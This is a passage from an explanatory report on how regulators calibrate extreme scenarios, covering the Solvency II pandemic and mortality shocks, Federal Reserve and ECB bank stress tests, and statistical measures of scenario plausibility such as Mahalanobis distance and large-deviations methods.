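CEIOPS arrived at 1.5 per 1,000 twice, by different methods. In 2007, it started from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 5 in 1,000 people across Europe, and treated it as a 1-in-200-year event. It considered some reduction reasonable because medicine had improved. But it warned that a vaccine against a new virus would take time and that the H5N1 bird flu was becoming resistant to the most common antiviral drug. It then proposed 1.5, a cut of 70%, without giving a calculation for the cut.

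In 2010, CEIOPS relied instead on a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which used an epidemiological model and put the 1-in-200-year pandemic at between 1 and 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 insured people in most developed countries. CEIOPS noted that the model did not adequately allow for flu viruses jumping from birds to humans, and that it left out other diseases, terrorism and earthquakes. It wrote that correcting these omissions would probably raise the estimate, and that data on pandemics were so sparse that any model would be very uncertain. CEIOPS kept 1.5 anyway, arguing that a lower figure was reasonable once insurers could no longer count savings on pensions.

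The next table applies several death rates to a life insurer that would pay €100,000 on the death of each of its 100,000 customers. For simplicity, it ignores money already set aside for these policies.

| Scenario | Extra deaths per 1,000 people in a year | Extra claims (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, world average for 2020 and 2021 | about 1 | 10 |
| Standard formula | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1918 influenza, average for Europe | about 5 | 50 |
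| Covid-19, Bulgaria in 2021 | about 6 | 60 |
| 1918 influenza, worst-hit countries | 10 to 20 | 100 to 200 |

The world average for Covid-19 comes from the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths over the two years. The Bulgarian figure is based on the rise from 108,000 deaths in 2019 to about 149,000 in 2021. Bulgaria, an EU country, suffered about four times the prescribed death rate only five years after Solvency II took effect.

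But the death rate of a whole population is a poor guide to an insurer's claims. Covid-19 mostly killed old people, and life insurance mainly covers people of working age, so insurers' extra claims were lower than the table implies. The 1918 pandemic was worst for people between 20 and 40, so if it recurred with the same death rates, claims could be higher than the table implies. The 1.5 therefore looks adequate for a pandemic like Covid-19 in most countries, but it would cover less than a third of the European average for 1918. Whether that is too low depends on how many deaths modern medicine would prevent, which CEIOPS did not try to quantify.

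It also depends on how rare such pandemics are. Europe has about a hundred years of good records, which include one pandemic that deadly, in 1918. For one event in 100 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the return period runs from 18 to about 4,000 years. The 200-year return period assumed for 1918 is well within that range, but so are many others.

A pandemic can also reduce the value of an insurer's investments. In early 2020, share prices fell by about a third within weeks. The standard formula allows for this only through the 0.25 correlation between life insurance risk and market risk, which implies that severe losses from the two seldom coincide.

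### Why a 1-in-200-year loss is hard to estimate

Fifty years of independent data have a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of containing no 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer would need about 600 years of records for a 95% chance of having seen at least one. With a shorter record, it has to fit a curve to the losses it has seen and estimate the 1-in-200-year loss from the part of the curve where it has no data.

The choice of curve can double the estimated 1-in-200-year loss. If an insurer knew that it loses more than €10 million in exactly one year out of ten, its 1-in-200-year loss would depend on the curve as follows.

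| Assumed distribution of losses | 1-in-200-year loss (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 20 |
| Exponential | 23 |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom | 36 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 45 |

The curves further down the table have fatter tails, meaning that the probability of a loss falls more slowly as its size increases. Fifty years of data would contain about five losses above €10 million, far too few to tell the curves apart.

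Insurers' own estimates vary as widely. In 2004, the consultancy Watson Wyatt asked British insurers how large a change they regarded as a 1-in-200-year shock over 12 months. CEIOPS reports that the answers ranged from 10% to 35% for a rise in death rates, from 10% to 60% for a rise in disability claims, and from 5% to 50% for a rise in expenses. Some of the variation is legitimate, because insurers have different customers, and some firms may have included risks that others counted separately.

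The choice of years matters too. CEIOPS studied death rates in nine European countries to calibrate the risk that people live longer than expected. Among people in their seventies, death rates fell by 10% on average between 1992 and 1999, but by 20% between 1999 and 2006. A simulation based on the same countries gave shocks of about 6% to 22%, depending on the customer's age and the length of the contract. CEIOPS gave more weight to the historical record and recommended 25%, roughly the improvement over the whole 15 years. This is an odd basis, since insurers had expected much of that improvement and the SCR should cover what they don't expect within one year.

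The evidence on customers cancelling life policies was thinner still. A British study gave quantiles only up to 97.5%, where cancellation rates fell by 39%, and CEIOPS extrapolated from there to a fall of 50% at 99.5%. That is reasonable, since a normal curve through the study's figures gives about 48% and an exponential one about 51%. But the study did not cover rises in cancellations, so CEIOPS assumed a rise of the same size. A Polish analysis that it used as support had at most four years of data per product, and the analysts had removed extreme values and outliers before calculating the 99.5% quantile. That may have been sensible if those values were reporting errors, but if they were real, the analysts removed the data they most needed to estimate the quantile.

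### What regulators do about the uncertainty

Where regulators lack data, they use expert judgement, often checked against other people's estimates. In 2007, CEIOPS cut its shock for rising death rates from 20% to 10%. It then found that 21 insurers with their own models used a median of 22%, with the middle half between 13% and 29%, and raised its figure to 15%. The regulation uses that value, as Better Regulation's *Mortality risk sub-module* shows. Such comparisons can reveal an outlier, but the insurers' modellers also lacked the data that CEIOPS was missing.

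Regulators also add margins for error. CEIOPS wanted correlations between types of non-life insurance to be set higher than a simple analysis of the data suggested, because bad years tend to coincide. It had found that German insurers' results in motor liability and general liability had a correlation of only 28% overall but were more closely linked in bad years. Such margins are vulnerable to being cut, however, because nobody can prove that they are necessary. In its recent amendments, the European Commission calls some existing calibrations overly conservative and promises to remove "unjustified layers of prudence".

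An insurer that finds the standard formula unsuitable can apply to use an internal model for some or all of its risks. The directive gives the supervisor six months to decide on a complete application. The insurer must show that

- it uses the model to run its business as well as to calculate capital
- its data and statistical methods are sound, and it can justify its assumptions
- the result gives policyholders protection equivalent to a 99.5% VaR over one year
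- the model can explain where the insurer's actual profits and losses came from
- it regularly validates the model against experience and documents how it works, including its weaknesses.

The supervisor can make the insurer run the model on a benchmark portfolio to check whether it produces much lower figures than other insurers' models. If an approved model or the standard formula fits an insurer's risks badly, the supervisor can demand extra capital, called a capital add-on.

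None of these checks can confirm the 99.5% level directly. A clean record over 15 or 20 years is weak evidence, given the survival odds in the previous section, so supervisors mostly have to judge the reasoning behind the model.

Past data can also become outdated. The amendments require insurers to have procedures to avoid relying too heavily on past events when they estimate climate-related risks, in internal models and when valuing their obligations. The Commission also suggests using plausible climate scenarios, though these involve assumptions that insurers cannot test against past losses.

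Because the shocks in the standard formula are fixed, insurers know exactly which scenarios determine their capital requirement. According to the European Commission, some reinsurance contracts cover only those extreme scenarios and offer little or no protection against smaller, more likely losses. Such a contract can cut an insurer's SCR substantially while transferring little risk. Under the amendments, the reduction must be proportional to the risk the insurer transfers.

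## What regulators mean by "severe but plausible"

The shocks in the insurers' standard formula are meant to match a stated probability. Bank supervisors instead ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". A scenario must do enough damage to be worth testing, but not so much that a bank's managers can dismiss it.

### The official wordings

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) use "severe but plausible" to describe what a stress test is, but do not define it. The current version, which replaced them in 2018, asks for scenarios that are severe and varied enough to be "a meaningful test of banks' resilience", and then restates this as "sufficiently severe but plausible". Neither wording specifies how large a shock should be, such as how far house prices should fall.

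The European Banking Authority (EBA) came closer to a definition in its 2018 guidelines for banks' own stress tests. Under the guidelines, a scenario's plausibility depends on whether it fits current economic conditions, has a coherent story behind it and has some support from history or a probability distribution. The EBA adds that scenarios need not be limited to past experience and that expert judgement should play a key role.

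Other regulators use similar words for different purposes.

| Standard | Wording | Numbers fixed by the rules | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel guidelines for banks | Severe but plausible | None | Every shock |
| EU-wide bank test | Adverse scenario | None | Every shock, chosen afresh for each test |
| Federal Reserve test | Severely adverse scenario | Ranges or minimums for some variables, such as unemployment of at least 10% | The choice within each range, and when to depart from it |
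| Bank of England capital test | Severe and broad tail-risk scenario | None | Every shock, chosen afresh for each test |
| UK operational resilience rules | Severe but plausible disruption | None, but each firm sets the longest disruption it could tolerate | How bad the disruption is |
| International standards for clearing houses | Extreme but plausible market conditions | The number of members that default | How far prices move |

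The UK operational resilience rules aim to keep services running. If a bank decides that its customers could cope without payments for one day, it must show that it could restore payments within that time after, for example, a serious cyberattack. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that a firm may miss its own limit if essential infrastructure such as the power or telephone network fails.

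A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers of securities or derivatives and bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. It collects deposits, called margin, which must cover at least 99% of the estimated changes in the value of each member's positions. For losses beyond that, it needs enough further resources to survive the default of the member that would cost it most, or of two members if it is especially complex or important in several countries. Unlike the margin requirement, this requirement sets no probability and defines the extreme case only by the number of defaults and the word "plausible".

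EU law requires a clearing house's scenarios to include the most extreme market movements of the past 30 years. If the clearing house believes that one of these could not plausibly happen again, it must justify the omission to its supervisor.

The Federal Reserve has considered attaching a probability to its scenario and decided against it. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), its proposal to revise its stress-testing rules, describes the method it rejected. Economists would make a forecast with a large model of the economy, then pick an outcome from, say, the worst 5% or 1% of the possibilities around it. The Federal Reserve objects that the result would depend on the model, and that people judge a bad economy by how high unemployment gets, not by how far the economy is from a forecast. It prefers to start from past recessions, which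 guarantees that the scenario includes a recession.

The proposal instead turns "severe but plausible" into a range for most financial variables. The Federal Reserve expects the lower end to be the least stress that people would find credible, and the upper end to be the most severe outcome that is still plausible. For share prices, the range is a fall of between 40% and 60%. One reason for not extending it to 65% was that a fall of that size has not occurred in post-war US data. But US shares lost more than 80% of their value between 1929 and 1932, so the upper end depends on starting the record after 1945.

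### Plausible, probable, possible and precedented

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out, precedented if something like it has happened before, and probable if it is likely to happen. It is plausible if an informed person can give a believable account of how it would come about from present conditions.

Stress scenarios are improbable by design. No supervisor expects 10% unemployment next year. But a believable story can distort people's sense of probability. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Likewise,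 a detailed scenario that includes a 30% fall in house prices may seem more plausible than the fall alone, even though it is less probable.

A repeat of 2008 is clearly plausible, but supervisors still have to decide what would be repeated. In that recession, US unemployment rose by about five percentage points, to 10%. If the next recession began with unemployment at 7%, a repeat could mean the same 10% peak or the same five-point rise, to 12%. Both fit the Federal Reserve's rule that unemployment rises by 3 to 5 points and normally reaches at least 10%. The cause could also differ. The market for securities backed by risky home loans is far smaller than it was, so a crisis of the same size with a different cause is more plausible than an exact repeat.

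**A nationwide fall in house prices** was a harder case in 2006, because the United States had not seen a large one since the 1930s. Prices had fallen regionally in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s, and the Federal Reserve notes that each fall set off a regional banking crisis. The lack of a national precedent could make a national fall seem implausible, but it did not explain why the causes of the regional falls could not occur everywhere at once. The usual explanation was that local housing markets moved independently, which was no longer convincing once lenders loosened their standards nationwide. House prices then fell by more than 40% relative to incomes.

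In 2019, a pandemic had precedents in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and insurers already held capital against the deaths it would cause. But there was no modern precedent for governments closing much of the economy. In the scenario that the Federal Reserve published in February 2020, unemployment rose to 10% by the second half of 2021. The actual rate was almost 15% in April 2020. Large banks survived, helped by huge government payments to households and businesses.

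The Federal Reserve uses the pandemic selectively as a precedent. It excluded the pandemic recession when it derived its range for unemployment, on the grounds that the episode was unique, but included the pandemic when it set the range for the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate. There are reasons for both choices. The jump in unemployment, for example, was unusually brief. But the exclusion shows that supervisors can leave an event that has happened out of what they treat as a plausible scenario.

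The Federal Reserve concedes that no single scenario can cover every contingency. It aims to make the scenario severe enough that banks able to withstand it could also survive other plausible events that would cause losses of a similar size. By that reasoning, the 2020 scenario could be useful without mentioning a virus. But the argument fails for events that cause much larger losses or cause them in ways the scenario leaves out.

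### Why the tests before 2008 were too mild

Banks had been running their own stress tests for years before the financial crisis began. According to the Basel Committee, the scenarios that banks called "severe" typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, or €250 million for a bank that earned €1 billion a year.

The Committee found several reasons for this. Banks relied on data from a long period of stability, which included few large shocks and no history of the new mortgage securities. They assumed a crisis would be short and overlooked how their own reactions could make it worse, for instance if many banks tried to sell the same assets. Departments also ran their tests separately. At some banks, the staff who made home loans were already cutting back on risky mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by those mortgages.

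Some risk managers proposed harsher scenarios, but at many banks they struggled to win support from senior management. Boards and executives often regarded extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. The requirement that scenarios be plausible was meant to keep them realistic, but it also gave senior managers a reason to reject the ones they most needed to consider.

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, attributed banks' modest stress scenarios partly to poor incentives in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009). He recalled a meeting before the crisis at which officials asked banks why their scenarios were so modest. One participant replied that staff had no incentive to show their managers a severe test. If such a shock came, they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue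 the bank anyway. *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*, a news report on the speech, adds that Haldane also blamed short memories. Financial crises had come about ten years apart, and he suggested that risk managers tended to forget anything older than that and that their models tended to leave it out.

Haldane's story about incentives rests largely on one person's remark, but it fits the Committee's finding that managers resisted severe scenarios. Better methods might have been enough to fix a lack of data and imagination, but if banks preferred mild scenarios, someone else had to choose the scenarios. The Committee recommended that supervisors consider running tests with a common scenario for all banks, and today's large public tests use one.

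Supervisors can also choose poor scenarios. The Federal Reserve cites research by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who found that the official stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, contributed to their failure in 2008. The Federal Reserve's first test, in early 2009, assumed unemployment of 8.9% for that year. This was higher than in most post-war recessions, but the rate had already reached 8.5% by March and peaked at 10% in October. Regulators used the test to decide how much new capital banks had to raise, so a scenario that was too mild could have left some banks short of capital during the crisis.

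### From a story to a loss: the Federal Reserve's 2026 test

Supervisors begin with a narrative. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, and share and corporate bond prices collapse. Households spend less, companies cut jobs and investment, and a long global recession follows.

The next step is to turn the narrative into a path for each economic variable, quarter by quarter. The Federal Reserve starts with unemployment, which it considers the best single indicator of a bad economy. Unemployment was 4.5% at the end of 2025 and rises to 10% in the seventh quarter of the scenario. The proposed rules prescribe a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. With these figures, unemployment after t quarters is

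u(t) = 4.5 + 5.5 × (2t/7 − t²/49), for t from 0 to 7.

It rises by about 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter but by only 0.1 in the seventh. A sudden rise is harder on banks because it gives them less time to adapt.

A small economic model then calculates other variables from this level of unemployment. It uses Okun's law, the observed relationship between unemployment and output, to estimate the fall in GDP. High unemployment also lowers inflation in the model, and the central bank responds by cutting short-term interest rates almost to zero.

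Asset prices follow separate rules, most of which are part of the 2025 proposal. Share prices fall further in the scenario if they rose strongly in the previous year. They rose 16% in 2025, so the scenario has them falling 58%, close to the maximum of 60%. For commercial property, the Federal Reserve chose a fall of 39% from a range of 30% to 45%. House prices fall until their ratio to income per person is at least 25% lower, or down to its low point after the 2008 crisis if that is a larger fall. For the economies of the euro area, the UK and Japan, the Federal Reserve copied the shortfall in output from 2008 and 2009.

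The finished scenario is harsher than the previous year's in some respects and milder in others.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| GDP | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
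| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | Up 3.9 points to 5.0% | Up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

Whether the 2026 scenario is more severe than the 2025 one depends on the bank. It would be harsher for a lender to office developers but might be milder for a mortgage lender.

The Federal Reserve uses 21 models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters, based on the scenario and detailed data on the bank's loans and investments. The models assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so that a bank cannot pass the test by refusing to lend. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock, and some must absorb the default of their largest trading partner.

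The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks and projected total losses of $708 billion. Loans account for $625 billion, or 6.9% of average loan balances. Projected losses are $203 billion on credit cards, a loss rate of 17.1%, and about $23 billion on ordinary home mortgages, a loss rate of 1.5%. Trading losses and defaults by trading partners add $37 billion.

Even so, the banks' combined CET1 ratio falls only from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum, and recovers to 12.7% by the end. The fall is small because banks keep earning money in the scenario. They make $719 billion before losses over the nine quarters and end with a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. The ratio still dips because banks must set money aside for bad loans early on, while the income arrives gradually. The income projection matters as much as the loss projection, since losses of $708 billion equal about 5.6% of risk-weighted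 assets and would have cut the ratio to roughly 7% without that income.

Individual banks' results also vary widely around the average. First Citizens' ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest of the 32. Deutsche Bank's US business loses more than eight percentage points but starts at 22.6%.

### How the Federal Reserve is changing its scenarios

A bank's stress test result normally determines part of its capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer is the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio during the test plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls by three percentage points and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%, which it needs on top of the 4.5% minimum CET1 ratio. Banks therefore care a great deal about how the Federal Reserve chooses the scenario and builds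 the models.

In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the results of two successive tests so that buffers would change less from year to year. In October, it proposed publishing full documentation of its models every year and inviting comments on important changes before using them. It would also publish each draft scenario for comment, which means moving the starting date of the test from the end of December to the end of September. The same proposal includes the new ranges for share prices, bond yields and other variables.

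The Federal Reserve applied parts of this plan in 2026, before the rules were final, by publishing the draft scenario for comment and following the proposed ranges. Its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) records five responses. The Federal Reserve also voted in February to leave existing stress capital buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with revised models. The 2026 test therefore did not change any bank's capital requirement. In June, it was still reviewing comments on the proposals.

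Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in the models and lets banks plan their capital. But a bank that knows the scenario and the equations in advance can also move into assets for which the test projects small losses. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks might reduce their capital requirements this way by more than they reduce their risk. It is relying on severe scenarios and on its freedom to choose within the ranges to limit the problem. Narrower ranges leave it less freedom, however, and the proposal makes them as narrow as the Federal Reserve thinks they can be.

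### When every bank passes

All 32 banks stayed above the minimum in 2026, as all 22 had the year before. The test may be too easy, or banks may be passing because they now hold more capital, as the tests were meant to ensure. The common equity ratios of the tested banks have more than doubled since 2009, and their common equity has grown by over $1 trillion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that the 2026 results "underscore the strength of the banking system".

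The reply is a good one for capital. Because the buffer depends on how far a bank's capital ratio falls in the test, a bank that passes comfortably in a normal year can still end up with a higher capital requirement. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to what the test achieves.

The size of the fall is a better guide, and it has been shrinking. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, though the comparison is imperfect because ten more banks took part in 2026 than in 2025. The Federal Reserve projected higher loan losses than the year before, and the only offsetting factor it describes in detail is higher interest income. This came partly from banks' recent growth and partly from the scenario, in which long-term interest rates fall less than in the 2025 scenario. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress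 test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) concludes that the good result came from the interest rate assumptions and did not reflect better loans. That is a fair reason not to treat the smaller fall as proof of safer lending, but it does not show that the banks are weak. Their actual combined CET1 ratio has slipped, however, from 13.2% at the end of 2024 to 12.4% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026).

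A severe scenario can also omit the risk that causes a bank to fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors withdrew their money. It was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the test would have been a poor warning, because interest rates fell in the main scenarios of both 2022 and 2023. They fall again in the 2026 scenario. By contrast, the Bank of England tested UK banks in 2025 against a rise in its main interest rate to 8%.

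## How plausibility is measured

Supervisors mostly judge for themselves whether a scenario is plausible. *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis* (Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that the International Monetary Fund asked for "exceptional but plausible" scenarios without clearly defining either word. These researchers and others have tried to quantify plausibility. All the main methods fit a statistical model to past data and use it to judge how unusual a scenario is.

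### Distance from an average year

The best-known method comes from Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. A bank sets a limit on how far a scenario may be from an average year, then searches all the scenarios within that limit for the one that would cost it most. The measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, a statistic from the 1930s:

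Maha(r) = √( (r − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (r − μ) ).

Here r lists the values of the risk factors in the scenario, such as GDP and interest rates, and μ lists their averages. Cov is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each factor usually varies and how closely the factors move together. With a single factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several factors, a scenario that fits the usual correlations is closer to the average than one that goes against them.

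Suppose the two factors are GDP and house prices, both rescaled so that their yearly changes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. For changes of x and y, the formula becomes

Maha = √( (x² − 2 × 0.6 × xy + y²) / (1 − 0.6²) ).

If GDP and house prices both fall by 3 standard deviations, the distance is √(7.2/0.64), or about 3.4. If GDP falls by 3 and house prices rise by 3, it is √(28.8/0.64), or about 6.7. Each factor moves equally far in both scenarios, but the second is twice as distant because GDP and house prices rarely move in opposite directions.

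That result depends on the accuracy of the estimated correlation. If the correlation were zero, both scenarios would have a distance of 4.2. Correlations can also change after a bank has estimated them. In 2022, share and bond prices fell together after two decades of mostly moving in opposite directions.

The distance also helps when a supervisor prescribes only one factor, say a fall in GDP of 3 standard deviations. If house prices stay at their average, the distance is 3.75. If they fall by 1.8 standard deviations, as the correlation predicts (0.6 × 3), the distance is 3, the smallest possible. Breuer and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, the distance is smallest when the other factors take the values their correlations with the prescribed factor predict. A scenario that shocks one variable and leaves everything else unchanged is therefore less plausible than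 one that includes the usual knock-on effects.

### Searching for the worst loss

Suppose a bank loses €1 million for each standard deviation that GDP falls, and another €1 million for each standard deviation that house prices fall. If it considers only scenarios within the distance of the first one, about 3.4, its worst case is a fall of 3 standard deviations in both, which costs it €6 million. An investor that has bet on falling house prices loses €1 million for each standard deviation that GDP falls or house prices rise. Within the same limit, its worst case is a fall of 1.5 standard deviations in GDP and a rise of 1.5 in house prices, which costs it €3 million.

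Breuer and colleagues show how much a hand-picked scenario can miss. They model a bank that has lent €10,000 to each of 100 borrowers, either in euros or in Swiss francs. The hand-picked scenario is a 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42, and the last column shows the worst scenario at the same distance.

| Loans | Expected profit, average scenario (€) | GDP falls by 3% (€) | Worst case (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
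| Francs, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession barely affects the loans in francs, but a steep rise in the franc would cause heavy losses on them, because borrowers who earn euros would owe far more than they could pay. The bank would lose more than the €80,000 of capital that the rules required for these loans. The euro did fall from about 1.65 francs in late 2007 to below 1.10 in August 2011, but this took almost four years and the model covers only one year.

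The search also finds losses that arise only when several factors move at once. For the weaker borrowers in francs, with a limit of 4, the separate moves in the exchange rate, interest rates and GDP account for only about two-thirds of the worst loss, and the rest comes from their combination. A bank that calculates market risk and credit risk separately and adds them up can miss this part.

But the answer depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 4, the bank's worst case is an expected profit of €13,859 on franc loans to the stronger borrowers. With a limit of 6, it is an expected loss of €135,203. If the limit allows only smaller moves, the worst case is a fall in the franc, which slightly reduces the bank's interest income in euros. Only a very large rise in the franc causes mass defaults. Breuer and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the user, who must trade off severity against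 plausibility.

### From distance to probability

To convert a distance into a probability, an analyst has to assume a distribution. With two normally distributed factors, the chance that a year is at least a distance d from the average is e^(−d²/2). The table compares this with two Student's t distributions, which have the same standard deviations and correlation but fatter tails. (It uses the unrounded distances.)

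| Distribution | Distance of 3.4 or more | Distance of 6.7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 277 years | 1 in 5.9 billion years |
| Student's t, five degrees of freedom | 1 in 49 years | 1 in 1,024 years |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 1 in 43 years | 1 in 312 years |

If the distribution is normal, a year of falling GDP and soaring house prices should occur less than once in the Earth's history. Under the distribution with the fattest tails, such a year is only somewhat rarer than the 1-in-200-year events that insurers must survive. The more distant scenario is rarer under all three distributions, so distances are more reliable for ranking scenarios than for estimating their probability.

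These figures include every year that is unusual enough, even booms. The chance that GDP and house prices both fall by at least 3 standard deviations is much smaller, about 1 in 7,000 under the normal distribution.

The share of years at or beyond a given distance also depends on the number of factors. With eight normally distributed factors instead of two, about 19% of years are at a distance of 3.4 or more, because there are more ways for a year to be unusual. This created a problem for earlier methods, which set the limit as a probability. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two risk managers search for the worst loss on the same bonds within the region that contains 95% of the probability. One describes each yield curve (interest rates by length of loan) with seven points and the other with fifteen. The second manager finds a worst loss 1.4 times as large, only because of the extra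 points.

Setting the limit as a distance solves that problem, but the same distance corresponds to a different probability in each model. A regulator that prescribed one distance for all banks could not translate it into a single return period.

Clearing houses need many scenarios because their members hold very different portfolios. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir, 2021) compares each scenario with the most plausible one that would cause the same loss. For the bank above, falls of 4 and 2 standard deviations cost the same €6 million as falls of 3 and 3. Under a normal distribution, the first scenario has 8% of the second's probability density, so it scores 0.08 out of 1.

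Cohort and colleagues tested the scores on 264 bond portfolios. The original six scenarios always moved the yields on AAA-rated bonds and on all euro area bonds in the same way. Adding four scenarios in which the two yield curves changed shape in opposite ways raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.53. For one portfolio, a new scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the old one and had a probability density about 19 times as high. A harsher scenario can therefore be more plausible if the earlier ones omitted the risk that matters. They recommend the scores only as a reason not to reject a scenario, and leave the decision to accept it to the risk manager.

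### The ECB's three measures

Economists at the European Central Bank have applied several measures to the EU-wide bank stress tests. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a severity score based on past crises, where the average of mild recessions scores 0 and the worst crisis scores 100. If GDP fell by 1% on average in mild recessions and by 5% in the worst crisis (invented figures), a scenario with a 4% fall would score 75. The stress test scenarios' scores have risen over time, and the 2023 and 2025 scenarios are the most severe.

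The second measure, growth-at-risk, takes current conditions into account. The economists combine 13 financial indicators, such as share prices and credit spreads, into an index of financial stress. Using data since 2000, they estimate how GDP tends to do in the worst 5%, 10% and 20% of cases at each level of stress. By this measure, the 2025 scenario is more extreme than the 2023 scenario.

The third is a divergence metric, which runs from 0.5 to 1. It uses a model that predicts eight variables for each euro area country, including GDP, unemployment, house prices and share prices, from their own recent values. The part of each variable that the model cannot predict is called a shock. To make the model reproduce an adverse scenario, the economists have to shift the shocks away from their usual distribution, and the metric measures the size of the shift. They compare it to the bias of a coin,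 where 0.5 means a fair coin and a value near 1 means a coin that almost always lands on the same side.

If only the averages of the shocks shift, and m is the typical shift in standard deviations (the root mean square), the metric is

q = ½ × (1 + √(1 − e^(−m²))).

The last column of the table uses this formula to show roughly what the ECB's values mean.

| EU-wide adverse scenario | Divergence metric | Typical shift per shock (standard deviations) |
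|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | about 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | about 0.90 | 1.0 |

A three-year scenario with eight variables contains 96 quarterly shocks for each country. A value of 0.90 corresponds to shifting all 96 by one standard deviation, or just one of them by about ten. If shocks were independent and normally distributed, a ten-standard-deviation shock in a given direction would have a probability of about 1 in 10²³. The ECB's model allows for fatter tails, but the comparison shows why 0.90 should not be read as a probability.

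Figueres and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a scenario that is "severe, but plausible". Their support for it is weak. They cite the metric's inventors, who called a scenario with a value of 0.83 "unlikely but not completely implausible". In that scenario, the Federal Reserve promises to cut its interest rate to 1% and keep it there for two years, which is very different from a banking crisis.

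They also propose no upper bound, so the metric can show that a scenario is too mild but not that it is too far-fetched. An upper bound would work poorly anyway, because the metric barely distinguishes between very extreme scenarios. A typical shift of 1.8 standard deviations already gives 0.99, so all more severe scenarios score between 0.99 and 1.

The 2023 scenario is harsher than the 2025 scenario by the divergence metric but milder by growth-at-risk, mainly because financial stress was already high when the 2023 scenario began. Both rankings are reasonable, since the divergence metric measures the size of the shocks and growth-at-risk measures how bad the outcome is given the economy's starting condition.

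### Beyond the observed range

A firm's records contain too few extreme losses to show all the ways such losses could happen. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) proposes a way to create more extreme scenarios from the data a firm already has.

Large-deviations theory is the mathematics of very rare events. One of its main results is that when a rare event happens, it almost always happens in the most likely way. The bank in the earlier example could lose €6 million if GDP alone fell by 6 standard deviations, or if GDP and house prices each fell by 3 standard deviations. The first scenario has a distance of 7.5 and the second 3.4, so nearly all losses of that size would involve falls in both. Deo defines a plausible scenario as one that is close to the most likely way of causing a given loss.

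The method stretches each past observation by a factor s. It multiplies the largest loss in the observation by the full factor and smaller losses by less, according to the formula

new zⱼ = zⱼ × s^κⱼ, where κⱼ = log(1 + zⱼ) / log(1 + largest z).

If a storm cost an insurer 8 on houses and 2 on cars, and s is 2, the loss on houses becomes 16. For cars, κ is log 3 / log 9, or 0.5, so the loss becomes 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The insurer rescales all its observations this way and keeps those in which the total loss exceeds its target. Deo suggests using the smallest s that leaves about 50 scenarios. Under the method's assumptions, the rescaling preserves the most likely combinations of losses while making extreme ones much more common in the sample.

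Deo tested the method on simulated networks of insurers and banks, for which the true distribution was known. In the insurance network, a standard method that assumes normal-type dependence between risks produced no losses above the 99.9% quantile in 100,000 attempts. The new method came close to the true distribution with 1,000 observations or fewer. It also reproduced how many firms were in distress and how concentrated the losses were.

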